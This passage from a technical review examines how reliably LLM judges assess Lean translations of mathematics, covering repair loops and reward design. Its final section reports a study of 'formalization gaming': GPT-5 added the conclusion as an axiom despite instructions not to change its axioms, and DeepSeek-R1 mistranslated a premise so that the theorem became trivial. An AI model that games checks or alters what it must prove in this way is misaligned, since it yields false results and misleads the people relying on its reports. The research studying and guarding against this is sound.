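One rejected translation concerns a nonempty set of real matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. The exercise is to prove that the set contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the Lean version's conditions without containing the identity. GPT-5.2 scored this translation 6 and Gemini scored it 10. Three human reviewers scored it 10, 5 and 2.

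Human reviewers checked the rule's verdicts on the agent's translations and on 59 translations by Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover. One expert checked the agent's accepted translations. For the rest, the table uses the majority verdict of three reviewers.

| Translations | Acceptances confirmed | Rejections confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 67 of 70 (95.7%) | 54 of 67 (80.6%) |
| Aristotle | 44 of 46 (95.7%) | 10 of 13 (76.9%) |

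An acceptance is therefore more reliable than a rejection. An accepted translation has about a 4% chance of being unfaithful, and a rejected translation from the agent has about an 81% chance. The shop could act on either verdict without a review, but a user with a 1% threshold couldn't rely even on the acceptances.

For Aristotle, the rule matched the human majority on 54 of 59 translations, or 91.5%. Six of the 59 didn't compile, and the reviewers judged 47 of the other 53 faithful. Accepting everything that compiled and rejecting the rest would have matched the majority on 53 translations, so the two LLM judges added only one correct verdict. The agent's translations are a better test, because far more of those that compiled were unfaithful.

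LeanScorer matched the majority on 45 of the same 59 translations. It was nearly as reliable in its acceptances, with 36 of 39 confirmed, but only 9 of its 20 rejections were correct. It ran on DeepSeek-V3, an older model than either of the two judges, so the comparison doesn't show whether LeanScorer's method or its model caused its errors.

When the researchers raised the minimum grade from 7 to 10, the share of the 227 statements for which the agent's translation was accepted fell from 62.5% to 49.3%, and the share for which it compiled but failed rose from 24.7% to 37.9%. The comparison between the agent's tools hardly changed, since access to Lean's error messages still helped most and the specialized translator least. But the cost rule applies to the translations that a lower minimum would add, not to the average, so the shop should lower the minimum to 7 only if less than 10% of those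 added translations are unfaithful.

Adding a judge doesn't always make a rule much stricter. Gemini also accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all systems. In *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect with two smaller models. They made four slightly altered, unfaithful versions of each of 800 correct Lean statements.

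| Judge | Unfaithful statements accepted | Faithful statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 26.3% |
| Both must accept | 5.8% | 40.3% |

Compared with Qwen3-32B alone, the pair accepts 3.7 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful statements but rejects 14.0 points more of the faithful ones. If 30% of candidates are unfaithful, the pair is worth using only when a false acceptance does at least 9 times as much harm as a false rejection. If 1% are unfaithful, a false acceptance has to do about 370 times as much harm.

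### Better translators and the same judge

*Beyond Compilation* shows the effect of a low error rate in its tests of two newer translators, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Without tools, the two models produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements for each model and rejected 54 compiling translations in total.

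To find out why, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to Lean and the textbooks and had it examine each rejection. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked its conclusions.

| Cause of the rejection | Translations |
|---|---|
| Translation error | 4 |
| Judge's error | 32 |
| Faulty textbook statement | 11 |
| Judge's error or faulty statement, or both | 7 |

So only 7% of the rejections caught a translation error. *Beyond Compilation* reports that, with the same judge, this share was 71% to 100% for six of seven older systems that also translated in one attempt. The share could be this much lower even if GPT-5.2 judged just as accurately, because there were far fewer real errors to find.

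The review has two weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5 examined some of its own translations, and the procedure missed about one error in six when tested against human labels. But part of the result doesn't depend on either reviewer. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 rejected one model's translation and accepted a nearly identical one from the other model. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of them. In one case, the statements were textually identical, but GPT-5.2 gave one a 10 and the other a 2.

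Asking the judge again didn't help much. After five more attempts per translation, GPT-5.2 still rejected 37 of the 50 translations that contained no translation error, and most of its new grades for two of the four translations with real errors were acceptances. Requiring Claude Sonnet 5 to reject a translation as well only raised the share of correct rejections from 7% to 12%. Supplying the relevant library definitions made almost no difference.

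Under the cost rule, the shop should send these rejections to a person because a 7% chance of error falls within its review band. If no reviewer is available, it should accept them.

### Verdicts inside repair loops

Many systems use a verdict to decide whether to revise a translation again. If the only check is whether the code compiles, revision produces many translations that compile but are wrong. In *Beyond Compilation*, giving GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203. Accepted translations rose from 45 to 127, and those that compiled but were not accepted rose from 9 to 76.

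A high number of revisions is also a warning sign. Among runs with access to Lean's error messages, the rule accepted 82.9% of those with one or two steps but 11.5% of those with 19 to 24. Harder statements probably need more steps, so the extra revisions may not have caused the errors, but a long run is still a good reason to request a review.

The obvious remedy is to add a faithfulness check to the loop. Guo and colleagues trained a translator that stops only when its statement compiles and both of their LLM judges accept it. But an added check can also cause errors, because the loop may accept an incorrect candidate after the check wrongly rejects a correct one.

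The limit that Xu and colleagues proved for a fixed sequence of candidates has a general form. Let c be the share of problems for which the loop returns a correct result, and w the share for which it returns an incorrect one. A new check wrongly rejects a share f of the correct results and accepts a share m of the incorrect ones. With the new check, the share of incorrect results that pass lies between

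m · w and w + c · f

The term c · f counts the correct results that the new check rejects. The lower limit holds because the loop still returns any incorrect result that the new check accepts.

For example, suppose that a loop handles 1,000 problems and returns 800 correct results and 100 incorrect ones. A new check rejects 10% of the correct results and catches 40% of the incorrect ones. The limits are then 60 and 180 incorrect results. What happens between them depends on the later candidates:

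- The check accepts 60 of the 100 incorrect results, and the loop still returns them.
- It catches the other 40. Later candidates fix 30 of these problems, and the other 10 end in a different incorrect result.
- It wrongly rejects 80 correct results. Half of these problems later reach another correct candidate, and 40 end in an incorrect one that passes.

The loop now returns 110 incorrect results instead of 100, even though the new check caught 40 errors.

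In practice, adding a check also changes the feedback and therefore the later candidates, an effect the theorem doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues removed each of six checks in turn from their own system and tested it on ProofNet and on e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences with explanations. If any check did more harm than good, removing it should have reduced the share of incorrect results that passed, but no removal reduced it by more than 0.4 percentage points. Removing the check that compares each formal statement with its source sentence raised the share by 6.2 percentage points on ProofNet, to 15.2%, and by 17.3 points on e-SNLI, to 28.0%. These checks were therefore worth having, although the theorem describes a real possibility.

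A second theorem by Xu and colleagues puts a bound on the damage that repair can do to correct first drafts. The loop returns a draft unchanged if it passes, so a correct draft can become incorrect only if a check wrongly rejects it. People reviewed 25 problems each from e-SNLI and ProofNet. On e-SNLI, checks wrongly rejected six correct first drafts, and repair made two of them incorrect. Repair also fixed four incorrect drafts, so it still helped overall. On ProofNet, checks wrongly rejected four correct first drafts, but none became incorrect.

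Xu and colleagues also traced 13 revisions that lost the source's meaning. In ten of them, the judges had noticed no new problem. One of these ten added the premise that someone was human, which is easy to overlook because it is probably true. The loop kept the other three because they improved the theorem prover's result, although judges had reported a new problem in two of them. A designer can avoid losses like those two by not letting a better prover result outweigh a reported change in meaning.

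Error rates on one kind of text poorly predict error rates on another. The statement check missed 73.3% of the unfaithful statements on ProofNet but only 9.8% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems. On e-SNLI, a separate check for missing claims wrongly rejected 47.5% of the claims that were present.

### Binary and graded rewards

In reinforcement learning, the judgment becomes a reward. In a common method, the model writes several translations of each source, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. If every translation in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

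*MathForm* (2026) uses a binary reward. A translation gets 1 if it compiles and the model gpt-oss-20b judges it consistent with the source, and 0 otherwise. Training uses only groups that contain both successes and failures.

A binary reward wastes a lot of data when the task is hard. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write program specifications, gives partial credit for passing successive stages of checking. In 37% of the specification groups for its larger model and 47% for its smaller one, no attempt passed every stage. The models would have learned nothing from these groups with a binary reward, but partial credit still distinguished between attempts in more than 86% of them. For example, if none of a group's sorting specifications is faithful, partial credit can rank one that requires ascending order above one that requires nothing.

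A model trained on faithfulness scores may also learn their mistakes. The mean of LeanScorer-style ratings gave the stable sorting candidate 0.9 and the reworded faithful one 0.7, so training on that mean would favor a strengthened specification over a faithful one. *AuXSpec* has extra rules to block shortcuts that its stages would otherwise reward. *Physics-R1* (2026), which is about physics answers instead of translations, recommends a binary reward because partial credit can reward a wrong answer for being well formatted.

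The two recommendations are compatible because *Physics-R1* first selects problems of suitable difficulty, which makes its groups more likely to contain both right and wrong answers, while *AuXSpec* has many groups with no successes. Partial credit is most useful when complete successes are rare and least useful when the model can earn it without getting closer to the goal.

Other graded rewards come from a judge's general score or from translating the Lean statement back into English. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) adds a continuous judge score to its reward. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) rewards a statement whose back-translation is close to the original. It warns that a model may score well on problems with similar Lean patterns by matching the patterns without understanding the meaning.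 It also warns that the reward is less informative for topics such as limits.

A model can also get more than one binary reward. Chen and colleagues' ReForm system writes a translation, criticizes it and revises it. It gets one reward if the final statement compiles and a judge finds it consistent, and a separate reward for each accurate critique. Without the critique rewards, the share of faithful translations fell from 57.3% to 52.1% on a set of university competition problems, but didn't change on miniF2F or ProofNet. Rewarding accurate critiques therefore seems to help mainly with harder problems.

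When an LLM judge provides the training reward, the model is also rewarded for translations that the judge wrongly accepts. CriticLean-14B, which judged the final statements during ReForm's training, matched expert labels on only 79.1% of the ConsistencyCheck statements. After training, it accepted 92.2% of the smaller ReForm model's translations on miniF2F, while people judged 86.1% correct. The judge's errors didn't prevent the model from learning to translate well. On ProofNet, both rates were 69.4%, but the judge could still have accepted some wrong translations and rejected some correct ones.

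Wrong judgments also have different consequences in training than in a single decision. Rejecting a good translation does little harm because the translator can easily generate another, but accepting a bad one trains the model on an error. The strict pair of judges in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* is therefore a reasonable filter for training data, even though the pair rejected 40% of the faithful statements in its test.

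### A test for formalization gaming

A system that benefits from finding a valid proof might get one by changing what it has to prove. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion follows. The model had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove or disprove the theorem. Kim and colleagues define *formalization gaming* as an unfaithful translation that makes a proof possible when a faithful one wouldn't, regardless of the model's intent.

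The models did both tasks in a single response under three conditions:

- **Baseline.** The model could answer true, false or uncertain.
- **Directed.** The model had to prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem ran once for "true" and once for "false", so at least one of the two targets was wrong.
- **Nudged.** The task was the same as in the directed condition, but the instructions suggested that a literal translation might not be enough, and no example showed a model reporting failure.

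Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. In the baseline condition, 94% to 98% of the models' definite answers were correct. When the target was wrong, the models usually reported failure. Claude Opus 4.5 examined 124 wrong answers with valid proofs and judged the translation unfaithful in 29. These made up 17 of the 49 answers in the nudged condition and 12 of the 75 in the other two conditions combined. Nudging may therefore encourage unfaithful translations, though the numbers are small.

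In a separate experiment, models first wrote the axioms and theorem, and were then asked to prove the theorem without changing anything. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and in 59 of those it added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first step.

One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Proving the conclusion requires a link between the place and the event, which the axioms didn't include. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly and then added the conclusion as an axiom, but its final answer was "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included the remark that this would make the theorem trivial. Its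 final answer, "true", was correct, and the LLM judge missed the mistranslation.

The finding of no systematic gaming depends on how well the methods used could detect it. Kim and colleagues looked mainly at wrong answers, contradictory proofs and altered axioms, and checked only a sample of correct answers, so they could easily have missed an unfaithful translation that led to the right answer. Both models date from 2025, and the experiment didn't reward them for successful proofs, so it doesn't show how a model trained to produce them would behave.

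The two failures need different safeguards. A simple program can compare the axioms before and after the proof step and reject any run that changed them, which would catch GPT-5's additions. It wouldn't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because the same wrong premise appears in both steps. To catch that, a judge has to compare the premise with the original English before the proof begins.
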